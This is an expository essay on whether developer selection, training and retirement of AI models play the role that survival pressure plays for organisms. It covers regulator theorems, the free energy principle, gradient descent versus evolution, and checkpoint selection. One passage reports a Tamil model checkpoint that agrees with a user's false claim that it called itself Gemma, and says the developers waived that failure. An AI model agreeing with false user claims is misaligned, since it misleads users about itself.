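# Developer selection, retraining and retirement as a substitute for self-maintenance in AI systems

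## Why self-maintenance is thought to require a model of the environment

Self-maintenance is a system's own activity that preserves the conditions it needs to continue. Living things maintain themselves in this way. A cell, for example, takes in food, rebuilds its worn parts and swims away from poisons, and it soon dies if it stops. Self-maintenance is accompanied by persistence pressure, in which systems that fail to continue or reproduce disappear, leaving those that succeed. On this basis, several theories in cybernetics, neuroscience and physics hold that a system that must maintain itself has to carry information about its surroundings, or even a model of them.

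AI models differ from organisms in that engineers train them, pick one version over another, release it, replace it with a successor and eventually withdraw it. Developer selection is a name for all of these decisions about which models continue. Because it is also a filter, it might shape AI systems much as the need to survive shapes organisms. The argument that survival requires a model of the environment might then apply to AI systems too. Whether it does depends on how the argument works, and the argument is weaker than its popularity suggests.

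### The argument in two steps

The first step in the argument is that anything that lasts must offset disturbances such as temperature swings, food shortages and leaking membranes. The second is that offsetting a disturbance takes the right response at the right time, and a system can reliably match its responses to disturbances only if something inside it varies with them. So a system that copes well must carry information about what threatens it.

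Both steps need qualifying. A rock lasts a very long time without offsetting anything, because it falls apart slowly. The first step therefore applies only to things that would fall apart fairly soon if they did nothing, such as organisms. The second step shows only that a system has information about its environment, which is less than having a world model. A world model is an internal structure that distinguishes states of the environment, captures how they change, and can serve more than one task. A signal that rises when the water in a pond gets hot carries information about the water, but it is not a model of the pond.

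The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can find food with very little information. It swims in straight runs broken by tumbles, which point it in a new random direction. It cannot steer towards food, but it can delay the next tumble while the concentration of nutrient is rising. Nutrient molecules bind to receptors in the cell's membrane, which changes the activity of an enzyme inside, and that activity affects when the cell tumbles. After a sudden rise in concentration, the enzyme's activity drops at once and then gradually returns to its old level over several seconds. The cell therefore responds to recent changes in concentration and hardly at all to the concentration itself.

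*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a cell in a gradient a centimetre long receives information about the gradient at roughly 0.01 bits per second. The group's earlier paper, *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), calculates that a cell would need about one bit per run, around a hundred times as much, to know before every tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. Yet 0.01 bits per second is enough in principle for a cell to drift up a gradient at about 6% of its swimming speed, and real cells come close to the best speed that their information allows. The cell's internal signalling is so noisy that, in shallow gradients, the enzyme's activity retains at most a hundredth of the useful information carried by the molecules arriving at the receptors.

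Information therefore limits how well the bacterium feeds, which is all the second step requires. But the cell manages with very little information about a single quantity, and nothing in these measurements implies that it needs a map of where the food is.

### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970), the engineer Roger Conant and the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby tried to state the second step mathematically. They considered a system that passes through states s and a regulator that makes responses r. The state and response together determine an outcome, z = ψ(r, s). The regulator succeeds when the outcomes vary as little as possible, as measured by their entropy, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is zero when the outcome is always the same. Their theorem is that the simplest regulator to reach the lowest achievable entropy responds as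 a function of the system's state, r = h(s).

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would make the outcomes more uneven and so lower their entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator makes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response for each state does not change the outcomes, and it makes the response a function of the state.

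This result is weaker than the title suggests. If one fixed response happens to hold the outcome steady in every state, then h is constant, and the regulator counts as a model of the system even though it ignores the system's state. The theorem does not require the regulator to predict anything. Conant and Ashby also conceded that other regulators can do just as well without being models in their sense. For example, a thermostat that picks at random between two identical heaters on cold days keeps the room as steady as any other regulator could, and the theorem excludes it only because it is needlessly complicated. Low entropy also does not depend on which outcome recurs, so a regulator that held the blood steadily at a lethal temperature would count as perfect.

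Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that the brain, as a regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment. Their example of a cow supports this idea better than their theorem does. A centre in the cow's brain increases heat production when the blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before the blood cools. Regulation that only corrects errors always leaves some error, while regulation that acts on their causes can avoid it. An organism that lives close to the limits of what it can survive therefore has good reason to carry information about causes outside it.

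Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, found a theorem that covers every good regulator, but it changes what "model" means. Their agent has an internal state x and their environment a state y. At each time step the agent acts, the environment changes and returns a sensor reading, and then the agent's state changes. Someone chooses a set G of joint states (x, y) that count as good, such as all those with a healthy body temperature. The agent is a good regulator if G contains a non-empty set R that the pair (x, y) never leaves once inside.

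When the agent is in internal state x, its belief is the set of all environment states that occur together with x in R. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, so that after an action and a sensor reading, the new belief contains every environment state that the old belief, the action and the reading leave open. They also prove the converse, so an agent regulates well if and only if it can be interpreted this way. The model is of the environment whether the agent regulates a room or its own body.

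Even a doorstop satisfies the theorem. It has one internal state and does its job by staying still, and its "belief" is always that the world is somewhere in R. Virgo and colleagues raise this case and contrast it with a detective, whose internal state changes with each clue. Many simple agents in artificial-life research fall between the two, performing tasks with no apparent model. The theorem covers all of these cases because it allows the model to be trivial, and the model is something that an observer attributes to the system.

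Successful regulation therefore does not guarantee a meaningful model of the environment. Whether a system has one depends on how closely success ties its inner states to outside events. The good set can also come from any source. Virgo and colleagues suggest that it may be part of the designer's specification for a robot, or represent a biologist's hypothesis about an organism's evolutionary history. The mathematics gives survival no special status, which lends some support to the idea that developers' choices could take its place.

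### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from persistence itself. The lemma at the head of *Life as we know it*, which Friston published in 2013, concerns any random dynamical system that is ergodic and has a Markov blanket. Such a system "will appear to actively maintain its structural and dynamical integrity". Ergodic means that the share of time the system spends in each state settles down in the long run, so that one can treat it as a probability. A Markov blanket is a set of boundary states b that separates the inside, μ, from the outside, η, in a statistical sense. For someone who already knows the boundary, learning the inside reveals nothing further about the outside:

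p(μ, η | b) = p(μ | b) p(η | b).

If the expected inside and the expected outside, for each state of the boundary, also correspond by a smooth map, then one can read the inside as standing for a probability distribution q over what is outside. The variational free energy is then

F = D(q(η) ‖ p(η | b)) − log p(μ, b).

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the true distribution of outside states given the boundary. The second, the surprisal, measures how improbable the system's own state is. The divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprisal. A system that stays in its usual states keeps its surprisal low, so it looks as if it is minimising F, as a statistician does when approximating Bayesian inference.

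The inferential reading depends on strong assumptions. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) assumes that a thing and its environment together have an attracting stationary state, which is an awkward fit for an animal that grows, ages and dies. Albarracin and Sakthivadivel (2025), who work within the framework, call the result conceptually "a tautology" in *Resilience and adaptability in self-evidencing systems*, because it assumes a persisting thing at the outset and then offers a way of describing it. The result is therefore that any system that persists can be described in terms of inference, not that a system must carry information to persist, as the two-step argument claimed.

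Critics have asked whether this model belongs to the organism or to the scientist studying it. van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, separates the models scientists use to understand organisms from any that organisms use to find their way around, and argues for treating the free energy principle's models as scientific instruments. The philosopher Andrews takes the principle to be a modelling language. In its defence, *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) distinguishes two nested levels, the scientist's model and, inside it, a system whose states behave as if they encoded beliefs. *On the map-territory fallacy fallacy* (2022) argues that critics who accuse defenders of mistaking the map for the territory make that mistake themselves. Friston, in *The Physics of 'As If'*, uses the example of the moon, which at an astronomer's scale moves exactly as a sphere would. On this view, "as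 if" marks a mathematical equivalence and involves no pretence.

This seems fair as a defence of the mathematics, but it gives little help to anyone who wants to infer from an organism's survival that it contains a model. The philosopher Kathryn Nave objects in her doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), that pendulums could share this kind of stability with people. An equivalence that broad cannot single out the systems that track their surroundings. Engineers can install a model by hand without relying on the argument from survival. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (de Vries, 2026), for example, proposes robots in which minimising free energy is the only process that ever runs.

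Organism-like behaviour does not guarantee a Markov blanket either. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, simulated two reacting chemicals that form spots. The spots grow, divide, compete for the chemical that feeds them, and die. Pearson measured the concentration in each spot's core and in a ring just outside it, and tested whether the flow of chemicals across the boundary screens one from the other. Across about 96,000 observations of spots, holding the flow fixed removed only about 38% of the variance shared by the inside and outside. In a test sensitive to nonlinear dependence, it increased the dependence from 0.075 to 0.130 nats, a unit of information. The likely reason is that the flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so fixing it makes each side more informative about the other. Holding the concentrations at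 the boundary fixed instead reduced the dependence, but only by about a fifth.

A band of the surrounding field about as thick as a spot's radius did screen the inside of the spot from the field beyond the band, though Pearson points out that any short-range field would do this, whether or not inference is involved. The test used coarse summaries of inside and outside, and some other partition might pass. The result still weakens the idea that anything that holds together and reproduces will have the required boundary in the obvious place.

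### Information that a system needs in order to go on existing

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, ask which of a system's correlations with its environment affect whether it continues to exist. Their thought experiment compares two runs of the same population of systems in their environments, each lasting a period τ. The second run differs only in that the correlations between systems and environments are scrambled at the start. If the systems fare worse in that run, some of the lost information was keeping them in existence.

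Viability measures how well the system fares. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define it as the negative entropy of the system's states at time τ. A body is alive in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements its atoms could take, so a population spread over many arrangements cannot be mostly alive. Semantic information is the smallest amount of the original correlation that can be kept without changing the viability.

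Rocks swapped between fields crumble no faster, so a rock's information about its field does almost nothing to help it last. The same is largely true of hurricanes moved to other warm seas, even though a hurricane, unlike a rock, needs a constant flow of energy. But if birds that have hidden food for the winter are moved to random forests, many will starve because they no longer know where to find hidden food.

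The measure also separates useful information from useless information. In a small simulation, food lies in one of five places, and the agent starts in the middle one, knowing exactly where the food is. That knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. Only about 1.37 bits of it are semantic, because the agent can reach food in any of the three central places immediately and gains nothing from telling them apart. Information can also be harmful, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that sensed food and swam away from it. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes later work that added noise to a simulated forager's senses to find out which correlations its survival depended on.

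This version ties information to survival most directly of the three, and it doesn't require a Markov blanket or a stationary state. Its weakness is that the scientist chooses the viability function, the timescale and the boundary between system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit this, and reply that continued existence is at least a minimal good that nearly every other goal presupposes. They also say that they sidestep the question of internal models. Their method measures how much a system's existence depends on information, but it doesn't prove that the information must take the form of a model. The five-place agent suggests that survival preserves only the distinctions that affect survival.

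### The life of an AI model

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a file of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, together with the code that uses them. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on examples and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the wanted ones. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this a very large number of times. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. A later stage of training often uses a reward instead, which is a number that scores a whole answer or a finished task. The reward may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

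During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and compare them on tests. They release one to users. Later they may retrain it on fresh data or build a successor that reuses its weights, data, outputs or training recipe. A series of models linked this way is called a lineage. Retirement ends public access to a model, though its file may stay in storage indefinitely. At each of these points, people consult some score, such as loss, reward, a benchmark result, user ratings or revenue.

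The model does not have to keep itself going at any point in this sequence. Other people pay for the electricity, replace the failed processors and make the copies. Nave illustrates the difference with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which balances supply and demand. The centre depends weakly on its own success, because in a long enough blackout its backup generators would run out of fuel and it would stop. But its hardware would remain intact, and it would resume working when the power returned. A bacterium cut off from energy cannot pause in this way. Its membrane and enzymes make possible the activity that constantly rebuilds them, and without that activity they break down beyond repair.

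A file of weights is even more durable. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's test, with physical survival as the measure of viability, a stored model is like a rock, because scrambling everything it encodes about the world would not change how long the file lasts. The two-step argument therefore fails at its first step for AI models. They do not have to counter disturbances to persist, so the argument does not establish anything about what they must contain.

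### The substitution claim

The result changes if a model's viability is measured by whether it remains in use or leaves successors. Scrambling its information about the world would then soon be fatal, because developers would drop the model. According to the substitution claim, which generalises this idea, developer selection plays the same role for AI systems that persistence pressure plays for organisms.

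A recent proposal leaves the door open to it. Page (2026), in *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation*, puts forward the working hypothesis that any system which must adapt in order to persist, of carbon or of silicon, needs the same six computations. Among them are telling itself apart from its surroundings and rating what it meets as good or bad for its persistence. Page extends the hypothesis to machines only where they face conditions that require them to adapt to persist, and the open question is whether training, release and retirement amount to such conditions. (Whether a system that others keep running has anything of its own at stake is a further dispute.)

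The substitution claim holds only if developer selection reproduces the features of persistence pressure that the argument relied on, which gives four tests of the claim.

1. Continuation depends on what the system does. A bacterium that swims badly goes hungry. If a company keeps or drops a model because of a contract or the price of processors, whatever the model's behaviour, the decision exerts no pressure of the relevant kind.

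2. Doing well depends on tracking the environment. This is the lesson of the doorstop, which succeeds without registering anything. A score that a model could earn with fixed responses, or by some shortcut, would select for very little, and it takes separate theorems to establish what a given score forces a scored agent to represent.

3. Gains are inherited. *E. coli* did not work out its receptors and enzymes within one lifetime; each cell has them from its ancestors. Selection among models builds up in the same way only if successors carry over what made their predecessors good.

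4. The pressure covers the open range of conditions that matter, and not a fixed list. Cold, poison and thirst all kill, whether or not anybody thought to write them down. A score registers what its makers chose to measure, and a model can lose every distinction outside it at no cost, as the five-place agent could lose the difference between three nearby meals. Organisms meet this standard only in part, since selection has shaped them for the conditions their ancestors met and can leave them helpless in new ones. The comparison is therefore one of degree: how much of what matters gets a chance to count against the system.

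## Training by gradient descent compared with selection

A model gets most of what it contains from training, so the substitution claim depends heavily on whether training works like selection. The two processes are mathematically close, although they look different because an engineer usually trains one network rather than a population, and no network is eliminated along the way. A network with a single weight is enough to show the similarity.

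### One update and one round of selection

Each gradient update starts from the loss on a small batch of training examples. The computer works backwards from it through the network's layers, using the chain rule from calculus, to find a slope for every weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This backward calculation is backpropagation. The computer then moves each weight against its slope,

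w ← w − η · dL/dw,

where η is the step size, or learning rate. The batch is a random sample, so the slopes are noisy, and the method's full name is stochastic gradient descent.

A round of selection begins with many variants. Each leaves copies in proportion to its fitness, so its share of the next generation is its old share multiplied by its fitness and divided by the average fitness. Mutation then makes small random changes to the copies, and no step computes a gradient.

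Suppose a network has one weight, w, and its loss is L = (w − 3)²/2, which is lowest at w = 3. The slope of the loss is w − 3, which is −3 at w = 0. From there, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.3.

Suppose the weights in a population of such networks form a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 0.1, and fitness is exp(−L). As a function of w, fitness is also a bell curve, with mean 3 and variance 1. Selection multiplies the two curves, giving a third bell curve. Their precisions (one divided by the variance) add up to 10 + 1 = 11, so the new variance is 1/11, or about 0.091. The new mean is the average of the old means weighted by precision, (10 × 0 + 1 × 3)/11, or about 0.27.

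The near-agreement between 0.3 and 0.27 follows from the Price equation, a standard identity in evolutionary biology. When selection alone acts on a population, the mean of a trait changes by the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of the line that best fits relative fitness to the trait. This holds for any population because the equation only rearranges the definition of a mean. Frank (2025) points out in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that as the trait varies less within the population, the slope of the fitted line approaches the ordinary slope at a point, so the change in the mean approaches a gradient update with the variance as the step size.

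The philosopher Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, proves a version with explicit conditions. If the population forms a bell curve that is narrow compared with the distance over which the slope of log fitness changes, its mean moves by the variance times that slope. In the example, log fitness is −L, so selection with variance 0.1 should match gradient descent with step size 0.1. Selection moves slightly less because the loss is curved. It moves the mean by 0.1 times the slope at the point where the mean ends up, which is a little gentler than the slope at 0. With a variance and step size of 0.01, selection would move 0.0297 and gradient descent 0.03. The two would match exactly, at any variance, if log fitness were a straight line.

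### Variation as fuel

Selection also reduced the population's variance, from 0.1 to 0.091, so its next move will be smaller relative to the slope. Without mutation, the mean after n rounds is 3n/(10 + n), and the population needs 90 rounds to cover nine-tenths of the distance to 3, which gradient descent covers in 22 steps. If mutation adds back about 0.009 of variance each round, the population needs only 25 rounds, so the speed of a lineage depends on how fast mutation replaces the variation that selection removes.

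Selection cannot move a lineage in a direction in which it has no variation, however steep the slope. Gradient descent does not need this variation, because backpropagation finds the slope at a single point without trying any variants, and the engineer sets the step size. According to Frank, natural selection depends on whatever variances and covariances the population has, while the designer of an algorithm can choose a replacement for them.

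*On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) complicates this contrast by treating a network's random starting weights as a large pool of variation, from which gradient descent amplifies useful patterns and shrinks the rest. The comparison has some merit, since two units that start out identical receive identical corrections and never develop different functions. But this variation is among the parts of one network, not among the rival networks that selection would need, and training has no mechanism for renewing it.

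### Sourbut's result and its critics

The worked example relied on a population with a bell-shaped distribution. Oly Sourbut instead derived the gradient from a lineage that has only one member at a time. A parent splits into a perfect clone and a mutant, and the mutation is equally likely to point in any direction. One of the two survives, with odds that depend on their difference in fitness. Sourbut counts a step each time the mutant survives.

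When mutations are very small, the difference in fitness depends only on how far the mutation moves the genome up the fitness gradient. A mutation that leans to the left of the gradient is as likely to be selected as its mirror image on the right, so the sideways parts cancel on average and the expected step points straight up the gradient. Sourbut extended the argument to populations in which each mutation takes over or dies out before the next arises, and sketched a version in which many mutations spread at once through a population that mixes its genes. Every version assumes that fitness is a fixed function of the genome, which excludes rivals' effects on one another, and none allows a population to split into species.

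*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved that a neural network trained by small random mutations and selection follows gradient descent with added noise. The procedure adds a small random number, with variance σ², to each weight. It keeps the changes if the loss does not rise, and otherwise keeps them with probability exp(−βΔL), where ΔL is the rise in loss and β sets how strict the test is. The equivalent learning rate is βσ²/2. Simulations with shallow and deep networks showed the same correspondence for mutations of finite size.

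Sourbut called the result an equivalence with stochastic gradient descent, and a critic objected to the word, partly because the noise differs. In real training, the noise comes from the choice of examples and can be correlated across weights. For instance, if every example that pushes one weight up also pushes another up, the two always rise and fall together. The random part of each step in Sourbut's model has no such correlation. The critic also objected that the size of Sourbut's step depends on the steepness of the slope in a way that the learning rate of plain gradient descent does not. Finally, the critic thought the result close to inevitable, because a search that can only compare fitness at nearby points, and that treats all directions alike, can get a direction only from the gradient.

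Sourbut replied that engineers also constantly alter step sizes, for instance with Adam, a popular method that rescales each weight's step according to its recent slopes. The critic answered that engineers keep inventing such methods because the differences matter. The results of Whitelam and colleagues at least partly support Sourbut, because they show that the step-size rule depends on how strict the selection is. With a lenient test (finite β), the learning rate is constant, as in plain gradient descent. With a strict test that rejects every rise in loss, the average step has the same length on steep and gentle slopes.

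The objection about noise is harder to answer. Sourbut suggested that a varying environment could produce correlated steps in evolution too, but conceded that the proof did not match the two kinds of noise. Grimmer calculates that for noisy gradient descent to simulate an asexual lineage faithfully, an engineer must add random noise with a variance equal to the mutation variance minus any increase in the learning rate since the last step. The noise must therefore grow when the learning rate falls. Ordinary training does not follow this rule, and Adam also needs changes to its formula.

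"Equivalence" is therefore too strong, and Sourbut later claimed only that the models belong to the broad family of stochastic gradient methods. For the substitution claim, the shared average direction matters more than the noise. The objection that the result is inevitable even helps the claim, because if almost any local search ends up following the gradient, the direction in which training pushes a model depends mainly on what the loss measures and much less on whether the search works by eliminating failures.

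### Reinforcement learning as competition between responses

Training with rewards resembles selection more closely. An automatic check can tell whether an answer to a mathematics problem is right, but it returns only a verdict and no slope, so training has to try out variants. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and the check gives each a reward R of 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) sets out the calculation. Each answer receives an advantage,

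A = (R − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer gets only about 0.38. An answer gains according to how it compares with its rivals, as a variant does in a population.

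This kind of training also needs variation among the answers in a group. If all of them are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) aims to overcome this limitation.

Evolutionary game theory, which studies populations whose members interact, describes such competition with the replicator equation,

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄).

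Here pᵢ is the share of type i in a population, rᵢ is its payoff and r̄ is the average payoff. Types that do better than average spread. The same equation can describe a single learner if pᵢ is the probability that it gives answer i, a reading that *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) refers to as the "population-policy equivalence". (A policy is a learner's rule for choosing what to do.)

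Standard training follows this equation only approximately. A language model computes a number yᵢ, called a logit, for each option and converts the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(yᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(yⱼ). The probabilities follow the replicator equation if each logit grows at the rate rᵢ − r̄. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows that the policy gradient, which is gradient ascent on the average reward, instead changes each logit at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄). The extra factor of pᵢ makes the probability of a rare but better option rise more slowly. Suppose there are two possible answers, with a reward of 1 for the right one and 0 for the wrong one, and the model gives the right one 1% of the time. The probability of the right answer initially rises at a rate of 0.0099 under the replicator equation and about 0.0002 under the policy gradient, which is some fifty times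 slower.

Hennes and colleagues illustrate this drawback with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by showing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterwards. By the time of the switch, a policy-gradient learner plays tails so rarely that it adapts slowly. Removing the extra factor, a one-line change to the algorithm, fixes this. Using the natural gradient, which measures step length by the change in the probabilities rather than in the logits, also fixes it. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) uses the natural gradient to obtain the replicator equation, and *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) treats the equation as a convenient idealisation of real updates.

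Rewarding answers also reduces the variation that training depends on. Under the replicator equation, an option with zero probability stays at zero, and *Manifold Trajectories in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies this property to language models. Real models never assign exactly zero, but an answer with a tiny probability may never turn up in a group of eight, and the check cannot reward an answer that the model never writes. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) studies the resulting loss of variety, in which probability concentrates on a few of the words and word-pieces that a model could produce next. It attributes this mainly to the pieces with positive advantages, the ones that training reinforces. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly selects among options the model already had.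 Across three algorithms, it found useful corrections at only a small fraction of positions in the text.

In reinforcement learning, the competition is between responses. A response that loses becomes rarer, but the model that produced it is kept and used for the next question. Reinforcement learning therefore closely resembles selection among behaviours, but not selection among models, which happens when developers choose between checkpoints and versions.

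### Which differences matter for the substitution claim

The most obvious difference is efficiency. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of AI, estimates that natural selection on human ancestors could learn only a handful of bits per generation. It also had to fit everything it learned into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Gradient descent calculates a correction for each of billions or trillions of weights with every batch. The AI researcher Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that this is a difference of speed, because backpropagation computes the same update as natural selection far more efficiently.

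Engineers can test this view by replacing gradient descent with something closer to selection. Evolution strategies add random changes to many copies of a network's weights, score each copy, and move the original towards the changes that scored well. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues fine-tuned language models with billions of weights this way and outperformed established reinforcement learning methods on several measures. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is more demanding. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that it requires large populations of copies, as one would expect, because each copy returns a single score while gradient descent computes a slope for every weight.

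However, the two kinds of search find different networks. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) found that evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy on the tasks but changed the weights in almost unrelated directions, with evolution strategies making far larger changes. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that evolution strategies lead to broader coverage of reasoning problems than GRPO. It also reviews the evidence on whether their larger weight changes make a model forget other skills, and finds it inconclusive.

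If Anyone Builds It goes further and argues that a small genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so natural selection sometimes produced people who care about honesty, which was a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so it has less need for simple solutions. Another of Sourbut's critics pointed out a related difference. Evolution shapes genomes, which only influence what a brain later learns, whereas gradient descent directly changes the network that does the thinking. Buckman accounts for this by comparing training to evolution, and a model's learning from the text in its context to an animal's learning during its life.

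These points don't refute the substitution claim, but they affect the requirement that doing well depend on tracking the environment. A network with spare capacity can pass more of its tests with a collection of special cases. However, the argument about honesty is an informed guess, and nobody has run the comparison that would settle it.

A more serious difference is that training overwrites a network's weights without eliminating the network. A badly performing organism may leave no descendants, but a badly performing network receives a larger correction and continues to the next batch. The network continues through training regardless of what it does, so if the network is what is supposed to persist, the substitution claim fails its first test within training.

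Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, avoids this problem by not requiring populations or deaths. In Arthur's account, a system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary, some states last longer than others, and each new state lasts about as long as the one before. Arthur's example uses only one lock throughout, with 23 letter wheels. Spinning every wheel at random once a second would take about 10²⁵ years to produce a given phrase, but about ten minutes if each correct letter stays in place once it appears.

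Arthur counts stochastic gradient descent as a case of this. Weights far from their best values are on steep slopes and change quickly, while weights near their best values barely move, so good values persist longer. Variation is random in the lock but biased by the gradient here. Arthur sees little harm in that and compares it to selective breeding. One weakness of the account is that weights also stop moving where the loss is high but flat, so persistence depends on the steepness of the loss and only roughly on its height. Still, the account correctly identifies what training selects among, which is weight values and patterns of behaviour. These can come to carry information about the world without the network ever being at risk.

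Because training keeps the network instead of discarding it, it can also pass through stages that an organism could not survive. Arthur compares evolution to changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at every stage: HEAL, TEAL, TELL, TALL. Likewise, every ancestor of a living organism had to be viable. A half-trained network can be as useless as the non-words TEAD or TAAD, and training still continues. This makes the search easier without reducing the pressure to score well.

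Selection removes an unsuccessful variant without showing what it should have done, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change every weight. Training on rewards falls somewhere in between, since a reward grades an answer without supplying a better one. A lineage whose members all eat the same poison dies out, but a network that recommends the poison during training can be corrected and continue training. Training can therefore teach a model about dangers that no lineage could survive long enough to learn about. However good the search method is, this works only where somebody has scored the mistake.

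Finally, the loss contains no term for the system's own continuation, whereas fitness in biology consists of survival and reproduction. The loss in the worked example is a function of the distance between w and 3, and it would be the same if the engineer planned to delete the network after the next step. Some tasks do reward staying alive, such as a game that ends when the player's character dies, but they reward the survival of the character, not of the weights.

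This defeats the strongest form of the substitution claim, that training would press a model to maintain itself just as hunger presses an animal. Eric Drexler's argument about missing survival drives starts from much the same observation. The observation does not defeat the weaker claim that training makes a model acquire information about its environment, as pressure to persist would. The theorem of Virgo and colleagues does not specify where the standard of success comes from, so low loss can be that standard. A model that predicts badly because it lacks information about its environment receives corrections that tend to supply it, even though the model would have continued to exist without them.

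## Choosing among checkpoints, variants and successors

Gradient descent corrects a network and keeps it. Elimination begins when developers choose one of several candidates and neither use nor build on the others. The candidates may be checkpoints from a single training run, variants trained with different settings, or recipes for the next model.

Such choices pass the substitution claim's first test fairly well, since they usually depend on how the models perform. How much they achieve depends on how reliably a high score picks out a candidate that is really better, and on how much of that candidate's advantage reaches the next generation. Plant and animal breeders have to estimate the same two things.

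### Picking a checkpoint

The simplest policy is to keep the last checkpoint of a run. Many developers instead score the checkpoints on validation examples held back from training and keep the best. *PragReST* (2026), a project that trains models to understand implied meanings, saves a checkpoint after every update and scores each with the same judge that supplies the training reward. This selects a little further for what training already rewarded. Developers can select for something else by using a different score. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, ranks checkpoints by their results on only the hardest recent examples, defined as those on which the model was least certain.

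Developers can also overrule the score. For *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a language model built mainly for Tamil, its developers decided in advance that an eligible checkpoint had to translate about as well as an earlier one, use software tools at least as well, and pass every question about its identity and about crises. No checkpoint qualified, but those from step 700 onwards failed only one identity item, in which a user falsely claims that the model earlier called itself Gemma (a Google model) and the model agrees. The developers waived the item and made step 700 their finalist. The first author later chose the version to release, and that version still fails the item.

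The scores used to choose checkpoints are noisy. *TrialJev* (2026), which describes a system that judges whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, selected checkpoints by their loss on 15 patients. In one run, that loss fluctuated between 0.54 and 1.04 from checkpoint to checkpoint, so the lowest value was partly luck.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much luck affects checkpoint selection. They studied 75 runs of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of examples), mostly on mathematics problems. In a typical run, the best and worst checkpoints differed by 3.5 percentage points in accuracy. They then split the test questions in half, picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the last checkpoint of the run. The chosen checkpoint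 was ahead by 1.33 points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half.

Chang and colleagues found that choosing a checkpoint by validation loss gave models 0.76 points less accurate than the last checkpoint. Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers to separate validation questions did better, and using about 300 questions instead of 32 improved the result by 0.32 points. Even with the larger set, they could not distinguish the gain over the last checkpoint from zero. The training runs were small and results varied between models, but selecting a checkpoint within such a run seems to add very little.

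### How much of a winning score is real

Breeders have a standard way to discount a winner's score. A textbook chapter on selection, *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, sets out the breeder's equation,

R = h² × S.

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents are above the population average, and the response, R, is how far their offspring are above that same average. The heritability, h², is a number between 0 and 1. If a grower breeds from plants 7 cm taller than average and the heritability is 0.3, the next generation will be about 2.1 cm taller than that average. The rest of the parents' extra height came from good soil and other advantages that they do not pass on.

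For clones, which receive the parent's whole genome, the heritability is the share of the variance in the trait that is due to genetic differences. A copied model is more faithful still, because its weights are identical to the original's. All that separates a checkpoint's score from its future performance on similar questions is luck in the test. If each score is the sum of real quality, q, and independent noise, e, and both follow bell curves, the equation becomes

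expected real gain = S × Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(e)).

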